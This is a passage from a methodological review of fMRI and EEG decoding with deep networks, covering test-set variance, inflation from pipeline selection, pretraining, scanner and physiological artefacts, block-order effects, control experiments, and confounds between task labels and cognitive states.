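The working memory test set contained only about nine people, and all ten networks were tested on the same people, so this range is not a confidence interval for new people. As Eve and colleagues explain, retraining on a fixed split averages out the mistakes peculiar to each network, but it leaves the error that comes from which cases happened to be in the test set, which only new splits or new people can reduce.

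Some brain-imaging studies now vary both the data sample and the initial weights. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) combined ten random samplings of the data with three sets of initial weights, for 30 training runs per type of input image. *Cross-disorder Learning of Imaging-derived Joint Mophometric Markers in Alzheimer's and Parkinson's Diseases* (2026) reports that the AUC for telling Alzheimer's patients from controls varied substantially between the splits of a single cross-validation. It therefore resampled the data 1,000 times and reported the mean and standard deviation.

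### The best of many pipelines

Researchers training a decoder must choose how much to smooth the images, which voxels to keep and which classifier to use. When they try many combinations and report only the best result, random error looks like an improvement. If 40 pipelines are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will on average be about 2.2 standard errors too high, or 9 points with the example's standard error of 4.2 points. Pipelines that share the same data make similar errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows with the standard error, which is larger in small samples.

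Varoquaux demonstrated the effect on fMRI data from one person who had looked at faces and places. He reversed the labels in every other session so that no decoder should do better than 50%. With all 12 sessions, nearly 50 ordinary pipelines scored between 44% and 52%. The best reached 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. A researcher who had four sessions and reported only the best pipeline could have published a strong result when there was no real effect to find.

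Cross-validation does not prevent overfitting when researchers try many settings and keep the best. Hosseini, Powell and colleagues (2020), in *I tried a bunch of things*, call this problem "over-hyping", after hyperparameters, the settings chosen by researchers rather than learned during training. They used electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of electrical activity from the scalp and shuffled the labels so that they had no real relationship to the recordings. In each of 1,000 simulations, they split 24 people into two halves, tried 40 classifier settings on one half with cross-validation, and kept the best. The best setting had an average AUC of 0.516 on the half used to choose it and 0.500, which is chance, on the other half.

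That bias is small, but a longer search produced a larger one. Hosseini and colleagues used a program to adjust the weights of 64 frequency bands over 400 rounds, keeping the candidate that did best in cross-validation each round. They ran this search 16 times on data with random labels. All 16 final results were significant in a permutation test, but only one was significant on data that the search had not used, which is about what would be expected by chance. The permutation test failed because it shuffled the labels without retuning the weights, so only the results for the original labels were improved by the search. A valid test would repeat the whole search after each shuffle.

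Hosseini and colleagues recommend four safeguards:

- a "lock box", which is a set of data that researchers put aside at the start and use once, after they have settled every choice
- nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop chooses the settings and an outer loop tests the outcome on data that the inner loop never used
- preregistration of the complete analysis before anyone runs it
- blind analysis, in which researchers tune the pipeline while the true labels are hidden from them

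Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) in effect used a lock box, because they compared their 192 network configurations only on data from the training participants. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) uses nested cross-validation with held-out participants. It is a benchmark for decoding from functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which measures blood oxygenation with light.

These safeguards are only partly available for the HCP benchmark, because the data are public and anyone who designs a new network knows which designs scored well on the same thousand or so people. With 100 or 200 people in each test set, this kind of selection probably inflates accuracy by one or two percentage points at most. That is too little to cast doubt on a score of 95%, but about as large as the differences between the leading architectures.

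### Pretraining on large datasets

Most laboratories cannot scan a thousand people. The main remedy is transfer learning, in which researchers train a network on a large dataset and then continue training it on their own small one, a step called fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues took their network for the seven HCP tasks, replaced its output layer, and fine-tuned it on data from 43 people. The fine-tuned network distinguished two versions of the working memory task with 89.0% accuracy, where chance was 50%, and four kinds of movement with 94.7%, where chance was 25%.

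Wang and colleagues compared their pretrained network with two versions of a support vector machine, a common simpler classifier. The better version reached 69.2% on working memory. On movement, the whole-brain version reached 81.6% and the version that used selected regions reached 68.6%, but the paper's abstract cites the lower figure. The support vector machines had no pretraining, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of the architecture. The significance tests treat the scores of the five folds as independent. The 43 people were HCP participants, and Wang and colleagues do not state that they excluded them from the pretraining.

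Thomas, Lindenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating deep transfer learning for whole-brain cognitive decoding*, made the cleaner comparison, between pretrained and untrained copies of the same network. They pretrained two versions of DeepLight, one slice-by-slice like the original and one with three-dimensional convolutions, on six HCP tasks. They then fine-tuned both to name the kind of picture in the seventh, working memory. Accuracy on 50 validation people depended strongly on the number of people available for fine-tuning:

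| Network | People in training | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice by slice | 4 | 29.9% | 69.3% |
| Slice by slice | 400 | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| Three-dimensional | 4 | 25.0% | 73.1% |
| Three-dimensional | 400 | 82.2% | 83.5% |

With data from four people, the networks trained from scratch were at or near the chance level of 25%. Pretraining added 39 to 48 percentage points to their accuracy, but just over one point with data from 400 people. The three-dimensional network was about as accurate with pretraining and data from 160 people as it was without pretraining and with data from 400.

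Pretraining helped less outside the HCP. In a dataset from another laboratory, six people performed 103 tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of music was jazz. Pretraining raised accuracy from 33.0% to 38.0% for one network and from 43.7% to 46.1% for the other. The training and test scans came from the same six people, so this result shows that the learned features are useful for data from elsewhere, but it does not show that the decoder would work for other people.

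Pretraining gives a network more data to learn from, but a study with 20 people still has only 20 people to test it on. Thomas and colleagues could measure the benefit of pretraining for a network fine-tuned on four people because they had 50 others to test it on. A laboratory with only a handful of participants does not have a test group that large.

It is harder to decide whether the higher accuracy makes the learned mapping more trustworthy. It may, because a network pretrained on data from hundreds of people is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of four. Thomas and colleagues also found that the networks' internal activations in most layers were very similar before and after fine-tuning, which suggests that the networks reused features from pretraining. But those features were not sufficient by themselves. With the pretrained weights fixed and only the new output layer trained,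 accuracy on the working memory task was 54.7% and 64.5%, compared with more than 82% when all the weights were trained.

Reusing a pretrained model also carries over any flaws in its features. For example, a shortcut based on head movement could survive fine-tuning on a small dataset with the same kind of movement and raise the accuracy.

High accuracy also does not show which mapping from brain activity to cognitive state a network has learned. The two versions of DeepLight were about equally accurate on the six pretraining tasks (72.0% and 71.5%), but they used partly different brain regions. According to a method that traces each decision back to the voxels, the slice-by-slice network recognised tongue movements partly from the area of the motor cortex that becomes more active when the tongue moves, while the three-dimensional network did not use that area. Both relied more on regions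 at the front of the brain that are less active during tongue movements than during hand and foot movements. Thomas and colleagues consider this solution biologically plausible but unforeseen, and they recognised it only by comparing the networks with a conventional analysis of the same scans.

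## Artefacts that vary with the task

A decoder can beat chance on thousands of scans from new people and still identify the task from something other than neural activity. A confound is a variable that changes with the label and affects the scan without being the cognitive state of interest. If it does not arise from neural activity, it is also an artefact. Head movement is an artefact when people move more in one task than in another. The response of the visual cortex to the pictures in a task is a confound but not an artefact, because neurons produce it.

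A simple model treats the signal in voxel $v$ at time $t$ as a sum:

$$x_v(t) = s_v(t) + \sum_j \beta_{vj}\,a_j(t) + \varepsilon_v(t).$$

Here $s_v$ is the part of the signal that follows neural activity, $a_j$ is the size of disturbance $j$ at that moment, $\beta_{vj}$ is the strength of its effect on the voxel, and $\varepsilon_v$ is random noise. Preprocessing shrinks the $\beta$ values but rarely to zero. A disturbance can help a decoder identify the task only if $a_j$ differs between tasks in its average, variability or course over time; otherwise it just makes the signal noisier.

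The seven-task HCP benchmark is more exposed to artefacts than most block designs. In most designs, the conditions alternate within a run, which is one uninterrupted recording, so a change between runs affects all of them. In the HCP, each task has its own runs, so anything that differs between runs can also differ between labels. Decoding finer distinctions, such as faces versus places in the working memory task, largely avoids this problem because the blocks being compared come from the same run.

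### How each artefact reaches the voxels

When the head moves, a voxel that contained grey matter may contain fluid instead. Brightness changes most at the edges of the brain, where bright and dark tissue meet. Software can shift each volume back into place, but it cannot undo every effect. Movement also distorts the magnetic field around the head and changes how long tissue has had to recover since the last radio pulse, and both affect brightness. Head motion varies with the label when tasks require different actions. Moving the tongue or toes, as in the HCP motor task, is likely to move the head more than listening to a story does. The movement may be a fraction of a millimetre, but it affects thousands of edge voxels at once, and a whole-brain network can combine their signals.

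Breathing reaches the voxels in two ways. The moving chest slightly changes the magnetic field in the head, which shifts and distorts the image. Breathing also changes the amount of carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens or narrows blood vessels and so alters the BOLD signal across the brain some seconds later. The heartbeat makes arteries, fluid and the surrounding tissue pulsate. The HCP scanner takes 1.39 volumes per second, too few to follow most heartbeats, so a fast pulse shows up in the data as a slower wave. For a heart that beats 78 times a minute, or 1.30 times a second, the apparent frequency is

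$$1.39 - 1.30 = 0.09 \text{ cycles per second},$$

or one cycle every 11 seconds, which is about the length of a motor block.

Heart and breathing rhythms vary with the label if a task excites people, bores them or makes them breathe in time with it. This is a clear risk in *Focus on the Breath*, which decoded from fMRI whether people were attending to their breathing, letting their minds wander or thinking about themselves, because attending to one's breathing can easily change it. The researchers removed the variables describing head motion before mapping the most important voxels, but those variables capture only part of the effect of breathing.

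Physiology also changes over a scanning session as people become less alert. Health Imaging's *How patients' focus affects data derived from functional MRI scans* describes a blood-flow signal that does not come from neurons, grows during the scan and resembles a rise in brain connectivity. McLean Hospital's *Researchers Discover a Significant Problem in Brain Imaging, Identify Fix* reports that the apparent rise disappeared when researchers removed this signal. In a decoding study, such a signal would correlate with the task label if one task always came late in the session.

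The eyes are large, fluid-filled and mobile, so the signal from them changes when they turn. Depending on how the scanner encodes position, some of this disturbance can spread into nearby brain tissue in the image, even if a mask later removes the eyeballs. People move their eyes differently when they follow moving shapes, compare pairs of objects or listen to a story. Eye movements also change what reaches the retina and require neural activity, so a decoder that relies on them may be using a confound, an artefact or both. Scans contain information about the eyes even when people have no task to perform. In *Benchmarking resting state fMRI connectivity pipelines for classification*, Medvedeva, Knyazeva and colleagues (2026) predicted the state of people's eyes from resting scans, and the prediction was robust across scanning sites.

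Scanner drift is a slow change in brightness, which can occur as parts of the scanner heat up and the magnetic field shifts. Its effect depends on the order of the blocks. Suppose brightness rises steadily by 1% over a run of eight equal blocks, four each of conditions A and B. In the order AAAABBBB, the B blocks come four places later on average and are 0.5% brighter. In the order ABABABAB, they are 0.125% brighter. In the order ABBAABBA, the averages are equal, but a flexible network could still use the drift if everybody had the same order, because brightness would indicate a block's position in the run and the position would determine its condition. Varying the order between people prevents this.

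Scanner settings affect contrast, noise and how the image stretches near the air-filled sinuses. These settings vary with the task label when researchers pool datasets in which each laboratory contributed a different task. The HCP largely avoids this by using the same settings for every task. It also runs each task once with position encoded from left to right and once from right to left, two settings that distort the image in opposite directions.

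The HCP tasks differ in run length and in when people performed them. An emotion run has 176 volumes and lasts about two minutes, while a working memory run has 405 and lasts nearly five. Drift and fatigue therefore progress further in the longer run, and any step that removes a trend or rescales the signal over a whole run will affect the two runs differently. The standard protocol puts working memory, gambling and motor in one session and the other four tasks in another.

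### Order effects in fMRI

Bressler, Ciarlo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze*, examined these problems in a decoder of attention. People looked at images of a face superimposed on a scene and tried to attend to only the face or only the scene for an extended period. Because each image contained both, differences in the scans between the two tasks should have reflected attention and not the stimulus. An earlier study had used this set-up for neurofeedback, in which people receive feedback during the scan, based on a classifier's output, about whether they are attending to the correct part of the image.

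Bressler and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on runs without feedback, using either the whole brain or selected regions and estimating the response to each trial in several ways. As a control, they used only voxels from the ventricles, which had supplied many of the voxels used to win the 2006 Pittsburgh competition. They concluded that several common design choices had inflated accuracy, and that head motion and slow drift coupled to the timing of the task might have contributed.

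In their simulations, a fixed order of conditions inflated accuracy further. The effect was strongest when they summarised each trial by an average or by a response fitted with the general linear model, the standard analysis that tests each voxel for a relation to the task. This may be because BOLD responses overlap. If face and scene trials always alternate, the tail of a scene response contaminates every face trial in the same way, and a classifier can learn this pattern. This would be a serious problem in neurofeedback, because people would be practising whatever the classifier had learned.

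The slow haemodynamic response can inflate accuracy even in simulated data without movement or drift. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* simulated a block design with two conditions and found this inflation when volumes from the same block appeared in both the training and the test data, because neighbouring volumes resembled each other. Holding out whole blocks removed the inflation. The paper also recommends shuffling labels by block in significance tests.

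Some experiments cannot randomise the order, because a study of learning has to measure people before and after they learn. Milne, Staeubli and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal confounds emulate multivariate fMRI measures of perceptual learning*, studied black-and-white images made from photographs, which most people cannot recognise until they have seen the original. Earlier studies had found that after people saw the photograph, activity in the primary visual cortex during the black-and-white image became more like the activity during the photograph. The usual interpretation was that knowledge had changed early visual processing.

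Milne and colleagues tested four ways of distributing the images over runs, with four people in each design. Some designs produced a strong learning effect in the visual cortex, but they also produced it in the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and should not respond to what someone has learned about a picture. Activity patterns were more alike when the stimuli had appeared closer together in time, and some designs placed the photograph closer to the second viewing than to the first. After a correction for presentation order, the effect disappeared from both regions. The correction did not remove all information from the signal, since the visual cortex, unlike the somatosensory cortex, still carried information about which image a person was seeing.

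### Networks that decoded recording time

The most thorough demonstration of an order effect in deep learning comes from EEG recordings. Spampinato and colleagues trained an LSTM to identify which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. It was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. Each of the six participants had seen 50 pictures of one kind in a row, for half a second each, then paused for ten seconds before seeing 50 pictures of the next kind. The researchers then split each block's pictures between the training and test data.

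Recordings made seconds apart resemble each other more than recordings made minutes apart, whatever the person is looking at. In *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, Li, Johansen and colleagues (2021) suspected that the network had learned to recognise the block. They reanalysed the original data and recorded six more people, who saw the pictures both grouped by kind and in random order. The table gives results for the original data and for the first new person, whose recordings were the basis of the preprint *Training on the test set?* (Li, Johansen and colleagues, 2018).

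| Recordings | Test | Accuracy (chance 2.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test pictures from the same blocks | 93.7% |
| Original | The same, without frequencies below 14 Hz | 32.4% |
| Original | A person absent from training | At chance |
| New | Pictures grouped by kind | Up to 100% |
| New | Pictures in random order | 0.7–3.4% |
| New | Random order, with one arbitrary label per block | Near 100% |

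In the last test, each block mixed pictures of different objects, but the researchers gave every picture in a block the same meaningless label. The classifiers predicted that label almost perfectly but could not identify the objects. On the original data, they also exceeded 90% accuracy in most cases when given only a single millisecond of the recording, taken at a random moment, so their accuracy could not have depended on how the brain's response to a picture changes over time.

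Li and colleagues also trained classifiers on one recording of a person and tested them on another. Accuracy fell steeply but stayed above chance when both recordings presented the objects in the same order, and fell to chance when the order differed. Testing on a separate session therefore does not protect against these artefacts if that session repeats the order of the first.

In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020) agreed that slow drift had inflated the original score but argued that Li and colleagues had overstated the problem. After filtering out the slow signals and using only frequencies from 55 to 95 Hz, they still reached about 50% accuracy with a newer network. They also argued that the randomised design's 23-minute sessions without a break had made people inattentive and left little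 in the recording but drift. When they recorded a shorter randomised experiment and assigned arbitrary labels to its blocks, their four networks reached at most 11.4% accuracy.

That reply does not show that the networks recognised objects. A network designed by Li and colleagues predicted arbitrary labels from Palazzo and colleagues' own data with 15.5% accuracy when the six people were pooled and 19.6% when each was analysed separately, six to eight times the chance level. Accuracy for the true labels in random order remained at chance in their main analysis. Filtering removes slow voltages, but not slow changes in the strength of fast activity, which may come from tense muscles in the scalp. The 50% also comes from test pictures in the same blocks as the training pictures, so it may still partly reflect recognition of the block.

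*Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, 2020) makes inattention a less convincing explanation. In this much larger experiment, one person saw 40,000 pictures in random order over ten sessions, with breaks, and each of the 100 runs showed a clear response to the pictures. The best classifier was right 5.1% of the time, which was twice the chance level and statistically significant, while the type of LSTM used in the original study stayed at chance. EEG does seem to contain some information about the object, but far less than the block design had suggested. Ahmed and colleagues write that the signal in a block design "encodes a clock", meaning that it carries information about when it was recorded.

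In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put electrode caps on ten watermelons, recorded each for over an hour and divided the recordings into 40 blocks, following the schedule of the object experiment. A small convolutional network classified the "object" correctly 88.8% of the time. It also reached 69.8% on recordings of people who had listened to speech and seen none of the pictures.

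Their explanation starts from the probability of a label $y$ given a sample $x$, summed over the blocks $z$ from which the sample might come:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x).$$

A watermelon does not respond to pictures, so once the block $z$ is known, the sample $x$ adds nothing about the label $y$, and $p(y\mid x,z)=p(y\mid z)$. In a block design, this probability is 1 for the block's label and 0 for all others, so a network that recognises the block can predict the label. Xu and colleagues arranged the watermelon data like an emotion experiment, in which several blocks share a label. Accuracy was 88.7% when training and test samples came from the same blocks, and 24.7%, which is chance, when they came from different blocks.

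The best HCP decoders cannot have used this shortcut, because they were tested on people absent from training. Drift specific to one person does not help to decode another, which is why the original EEG result fell to chance for a new person. But all HCP participants follow the same schedule, and some disturbances follow a similar course in everyone. For example, people become less alert over a session, and tapping fingers or pressing a button to answer produces similar small movements in different people. Testing on new people who follow the same schedule cannot rule out these artefacts.

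A decoder's mistakes can suggest whether it has learned the time of recording rather than the task. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examined a decoder of imagined handwriting that tended to confuse letters next to each other in the alphabet, such as f and g, even when their shapes were not especially similar. This would make sense if people had written the letters in alphabetical order and the decoder had learned the time of recording. The HCP decoder of Wang and colleagues most often confused gambling with relational processing, which the standard protocol places in different sessions. This is some evidence against decoding by session, although the two tasks have runs of similar length and share a way of responding.

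### Head motion in the HCP data

*Data quality influences observed links between functional connectivity and behavior* (2017) compared head motion in HCP scans with 122 behavioural, demographic and physiological measures. Motion was correlated with 23 of them, including fluid intelligence, reading ability, weight and psychiatric scales. It also changed functional connectivity, the matrix of correlations between the signals of brain regions. A model that predicts intelligence from connectivity could therefore be accurate partly because people with different scores move differently.

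People who move a lot may also have different brains, so the study compared the same person on different days. The difference in connectivity between a day with more movement and a day with less closely resembled the difference between restless and still people, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the movement itself. Cleaning the data reduced the influence of movement and substantially changed links between connectivity and behaviour that earlier studies had reported.

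This evidence concerns differences between people at rest, whereas a task decoder has to distinguish scans of the same person. A person's general tendency to move cannot identify the task, because it is present in all seven. The comparison between days is more relevant, because it indicates that changes in movement within a person leave a consistent trace in the data. A decoder could use this trace if movement also changed consistently with the task. There seems to be no published test of whether the HCP decoders do so on the seven-task benchmark.

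Researchers cannot assume that standard preprocessing has removed the movement effects that vary with their labels. One common remedy is frame censoring, which discards the volumes with the most movement. *A Multi Dataset Evaluation of Frame Censoring* tested it on several task datasets and found that discarding 1–2% of the data consistently improved results compared with standard statistical correction. Other techniques often performed as well, however, and no method was best for every dataset and task.

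DeepLight distinguished pictures of faces, places, tools and body parts well above chance. All four kinds of picture appeared in the same runs and required the same kind of response, so movement probably differed little between them and is unlikely to explain most of DeepLight's accuracy. This argument does not apply to distinguishing finger tapping from listening to a story, because those tasks differ in movement, as do many of the 21 conditions that CortexMAE distinguished.

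### Control experiments

A negative control gives a decoder data that should contain no information about the cognitive state. For head motion, the natural choice is the movement record that preprocessing software already produces. This record has six numbers per volume, three for shifts and three for rotations, so a clip of 27 volumes yields 162 numbers. Researchers can train a decoder on these numbers alone, using the same labels and split of participants as for the brain data.

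If a decoder given only movement data performs above chance, movement differs between the tasks and the brain decoder could use it, but this would not prove that it does. If movement alone gave 40% accuracy and the brain data 95%, it would be wrong to attribute 40 of the 95 points to movement, because neural activity might identify the same scans. It would be better to test the brain decoder next on scans in which movement is similar across tasks. If its accuracy stayed about as high on those scans, movement could not be the main explanation.

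A null result from enough people and a flexible enough decoder would make the recorded movements an unlikely source of the score. It would not exclude other effects of movement, because the brain data may contain more information about movement than the six numbers recorded per volume. Those numbers cannot describe a twitch that begins and ends while the scanner is taking a single volume, or a change in the magnetic field when the chest moves.

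The ventricle control covers some of these gaps because the disturbance appears in the voxels being decoded. Ventricles contain fluid rather than neurons, so a decoder that identifies the task from them is using a signal that did not come from neural activity in those voxels. However, the signal may have leaked in from nearby grey matter, especially if researchers have smoothed the images or warped them to a template. Using only voxels well inside the ventricles reduces this risk. White matter provides many more voxels but is a less clean control, because it borders the cortex and may have weak BOLD responses of its own. If the decoder does no better than chance on either control, artefacts that affect the whole head become less likely, but those confined to the edge of the brain or the area near the eyes remain possible. The comparison should use the same number of grey-matter voxels as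 control voxels, since a decoder may fail because it has too few.

A cortical region that should not respond to the task can also serve as a control, as the somatosensory cortex did for Milne and colleagues. That region would be a poor control for the HCP tasks, because most of them require people to press buttons or move part of the body.

Resting scans can test for drift and order effects. Researchers can cut a resting scan at the times when task blocks would have occurred, label each piece as if it were that block, and train a decoder on the pieces. Accuracy above chance would mean that recording time alone is informative. A recording of an object without a brain, given random labels, can serve as a similar control. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025) prepared one for emotion decoding by cutting 40 one-minute trials from a watermelon recording and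 giving each trial one of two labels at random.

How well a rest control detects drift depends on its design. Palazzo and colleagues used the blank screens between blocks of pictures. They reasoned that if blocks could be identified from drift, a network trained on the pictures should assign each blank period to the block before or after it. It did so in 3.8% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the network and the frequencies used, compared with 5% by chance. They took this as evidence that drift hardly mattered. But the networks had never seen a blank screen in training, and the sudden change in brain activity when the pictures stopped may have disrupted their predictions. Training and testing on different parts of the same blank periods would have been a more sensitive test of whether those periods contained information about time.

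Measuring drift directly can also mislead. *Subject-independent EEG classification of imagined swallowing* checked whether signal strength rose or fell over 15 trials. In one of its paradigms, none of 30 people had a significant trend during rest, but six had one while they imagined swallowing. The paper argues that this was not an artefact, because an artefact would have affected both conditions equally. But an artefact can help a classifier tell the conditions apart only if it affects them differently, as a trend in one condition would. The trend may reflect practice, as the paper suggests, but the check does not exclude drift.

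Rest controls cannot reproduce artefacts that the task causes. A resting person does not press buttons, tap fingers or follow moving shapes, so a null result would be evidence against drift and fatigue as explanations for a decoder's accuracy, but not against movement tied to the task. To test for such movement, researchers would have to combine the rest control with the movement record, or have people make the same movements at the same times without doing the mental part of the task.

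## Whether the label names the cognitive state

A decoder could be accurate for the wrong reason even if researchers removed all effects of head motion and scanner drift from their data, because the label on a scan names a task. Psychologists infer the cognitive state from the task, and two tasks rarely differ only in that state. They also differ in what people see or hear, how they respond, how difficult they find the task and how fast it goes. Unlike artefacts, these confounds change neural activity itself, so cleaning the images does not remove them.

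### The language task and the motor task

In the HCP language task, a text-to-speech program reads out stories adapted from Aesop's fables. People then answer a question about each story by choosing between two options, according to *Language and the Cerebellum*. In the motor task, a visual cue names a part of the body, and people move that part in time with flashing arrows, as *Individual Brain Charting, a high-resolution fMRI dataset for cognitive mapping* describes. The two conditions in the seven-task benchmark therefore differ in several ways at once:

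| | Language (story) | Motor (right hand) | Where the difference is likely to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Synthetic speech | Visual cue, flashing arrows | Auditory and visual cortex |
| Movement | A button press after the story | Repeated finger tapping | Motor cortex, cerebellum |
| Pace | About 20 s of continuous speech | 12 s of movements timed by the flashes | Time course of the response |
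| Mental demand | Following a plot | Keeping time | Temporal, frontal and parietal cortex |

Whether a difference is a confound depends on the claim. The motor task is meant to study finger movement, so a decoder that identifies the task from activity in the motor cortex is using the right information. But a person can hear speech without understanding it. A decoder that identified the language task from activity in the auditory cortex would probably give the same answer if the story were in a language the listener did not know. The benchmark cannot reveal this, because language is the only one of the seven selected conditions with sound.

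Nobody has shown that the HCP decoders work this way, but some details are consistent with it. Wang and colleagues' network tended to confuse the gambling and relational tasks, which look similar. In *Design of Deep Learning Model for Task-Evoked fMRI Data Classification*, Huang, Xiao and Wu (2021) reached 94.31% accuracy on HCP task data. They write that their network's attention mechanism highlights brain activity "at the moment of reaction", which includes a finger movement when people answer by pressing a button.

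Closely matched conditions leave a decoder fewer ways to tell them apart without detecting the cognitive state named by the label. The language task alternates its stories with spoken arithmetic problems, which also end in a choice between two answers. *Differentiating language-specific from language-related network dynamics using dynamic functional connectivity analysis* reports that the same speech synthesiser produced both kinds of recording, and *The Relationship between White Matter Architecture and Language Lateralization* reports that they have similar lengths, word rates and intonation. A decoder cannot tell stories from arithmetic merely by detecting speech, so 80% accuracy on this distinction could be better evidence about comprehension than 95% on the seven dissimilar tasks.

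CortexMAE's score of 98.9% on 21 HCP conditions is more informative than the seven-task scores because many of those conditions must come from the same task, and the model can seldom have confused them. It must therefore use more than the difference between sound and pictures. But conditions from the same task can differ in other ways. In the emotion task, people match either faces or simple shapes, which look very different. Even pictures of faces and houses may differ in brightness, texture or fineness of detail, so a decoder could separate them without using the category of object.

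The two versions of the working memory task come closer to isolating a mental operation. People see similar pictures and press the same buttons in both, but in one version they compare each picture with the one shown two before, and in the other with a fixed target. Remembering the last two pictures is harder, though, and people usually respond more slowly when a task is harder, so difficulty remains a possible confound.

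### One label for two cognitive states

A label can also cover more than one state. In the "working memory" example from Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, repeating the last words of sentences requires only storing them, whereas sorting letters and digits also requires rearranging them.

If researchers trained a network on both experiments under the single label "working memory", it could score well by detecting activity that storage produces in both. It could also score well by learning two unrelated rules, one for people reading aloud and one for people listening to letters and digits, and giving both the same output. Accuracy on new scans from the same two experiments would be equally high in either case. A third experiment, in which people remembered pictures, could tell these apart, because only the rule based on storage should work on its scans.

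Thomas and colleagues connect this problem to hidden stratification, in which a model's accuracy varies between subgroups that the labels do not distinguish. Their example is a network that classifies tumours well on average but consistently misses a rare, aggressive cancer. They suggest that experts relabel the test data more finely, for instance by the cognitive state at different moments of an experiment. In the HCP language task, such labels could separate listening to the story from answering the question. Researchers could then check whether the decoder recognises both or only one, although the experts would still have to infer the states from the task.

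They also suggest generating standardised labels automatically from publications. A program might label a scan "visual perception" if the methods section contained the word "viewed". Consistent labels would make it easier to pool datasets, but they might not describe the cognitive state accurately. Nearly every task in which people look at a screen would qualify as "visual perception", including most working memory tasks.

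### Visual networks and poor performance

Kucukosmanoglu, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Networks and Performance Drive fMRI-Based State Classification Using DNN Models*, provide some evidence about what decoders of unlike tasks use. They scanned 56 people in up to eight sessions each. In every session, people rested and performed five tasks:

- responding as fast as possible when a stimulus appeared
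- judging whether coloured squares had changed after a delay
- choosing quickly between emotional images on opposite sides of the screen
- checking arithmetic expressions
- tracking several moving objects

The researchers averaged the signal within each of 214 brain regions and cut the recordings into clips of about four minutes. A convolutional network that slides its filters along the time axis correctly identified the task or rest in 81% of test clips, and an LSTM that processes each clip forward and backward in time did so in 78%.

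To find out which regions mattered, the researchers replaced the signals from one group of regions at a time with random noise and measured how far accuracy fell. The convolutional network's accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points without the central visual regions and 15 without the peripheral ones. It fell by only about 5 points without any one of the next most important groups, which included attention, control and movement regions. The LSTM's accuracy fell by at least 10 points whichever group was removed, but the visual regions were again among the most important.

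The measurements by Kucukosmanoglu and colleagues support the conclusion that the networks relied heavily on signals from visual regions to tell these tasks apart. This is narrower than their own conclusion, that differences between the task states are mainly encoded in visual processing. Coloured squares, arithmetic expressions and moving objects look different, so one would expect this result from a decoder that recognised the display. A decoder that recognised how people attended to the display could also produce it, because attention changes activity in the visual cortex. Other regions may still carry information about the task despite their small effect, since the network may be able to get the same information elsewhere when one group is missing.

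The other main finding is that clips the decoders classified correctly came from sessions with better behavioural scores (p = 0.015 for the convolutional network and p = 0.0002 for the LSTM). The researchers scored each session by people's reaction times in the vigilance task and their accuracy in the memory and arithmetic tasks. Every clip in a session received the same score, even if it came from rest or from a task that did not count towards the score. The p-values are probably too small, because the test treats clips from the same person as independent.

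If the link is real, the decoders' accuracy must have depended partly on something about the person, and not only on what was on the screen, because people who did the task well saw the same kinds of display as people who did it badly. That something could be the mental operation the task calls for, but it could also be keeping one's eyes open, staying awake or lying still. Someone who dozes off gives fewer correct answers and also has weaker visual responses. *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* found a similar link with 12 tasks. People whose tasks were easier to classify from the connections between their brain regions also performed better, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.39 for two sets of regions. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation between people, and the same alternative explanations apply.

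### Difficulty differences that cancel in the average

Difficulty can mislead a decoding study even when two conditions are equally difficult on average across participants. In *fMRI* (2013), the blogger Neuroskeptic gives the example of people who imagine apples or bananas in a scanner. Some find apples easier to imagine, perhaps because they had one for breakfast, and others find bananas easier. Many brain regions become more active when people concentrate harder. In each person, activity in such a region would let a decoder distinguish the two fruits, even though the region contains no information about fruit.

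The argument comes from *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* (Todd, Nystrom and Cohen, 2013). Suppose 20 people apply rule A or rule B to what they see, and ten find rule A harder while the other ten find rule B harder. A region responds to effort, and its signal averages 1.2% on harder trials and 1.0% on easier ones. The signal also varies randomly from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 0.2%.

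| People | Signal, rule A | Signal, rule B | Difference (A − B) | Accuracy of each person's own decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten who find A harder | 1.2% | 1.0% | +0.2 | 69% |
| Ten who find B harder | 1.0% | 1.2% | −0.2 | 69% |
| Average | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0 | 69% |

The accuracies follow from the best threshold, which lies halfway between the two signals. If the random variation has a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a person whose conditions differ by $d$ has an accuracy of

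$$\Phi\left(\frac{|d|}{2\sigma}\right) = \Phi(0.5) \approx 0.69,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula contains the size of the difference but not its sign. A conventional group analysis averages the signed differences and finds nothing, because +0.2 and −0.2 cancel. A group analysis of decoding accuracies averages 20 values near 69% and finds a strong effect. Anyone who compared the two results might conclude that the region represents the rule in a fine pattern that only the decoder can detect.

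In new fMRI data from Todd and colleagues, decoding appeared to reveal the rules in the prefrontal cortex, while the conventional analysis found no difference between them. Each person's reaction times differed between the rules, but these differences cancelled out across the group. When the researchers controlled for reaction time, the decoding results disappeared. Their objection applies only to claims of the form "Brain region A represents information X", not to the claim that a region's activity can predict behaviour.

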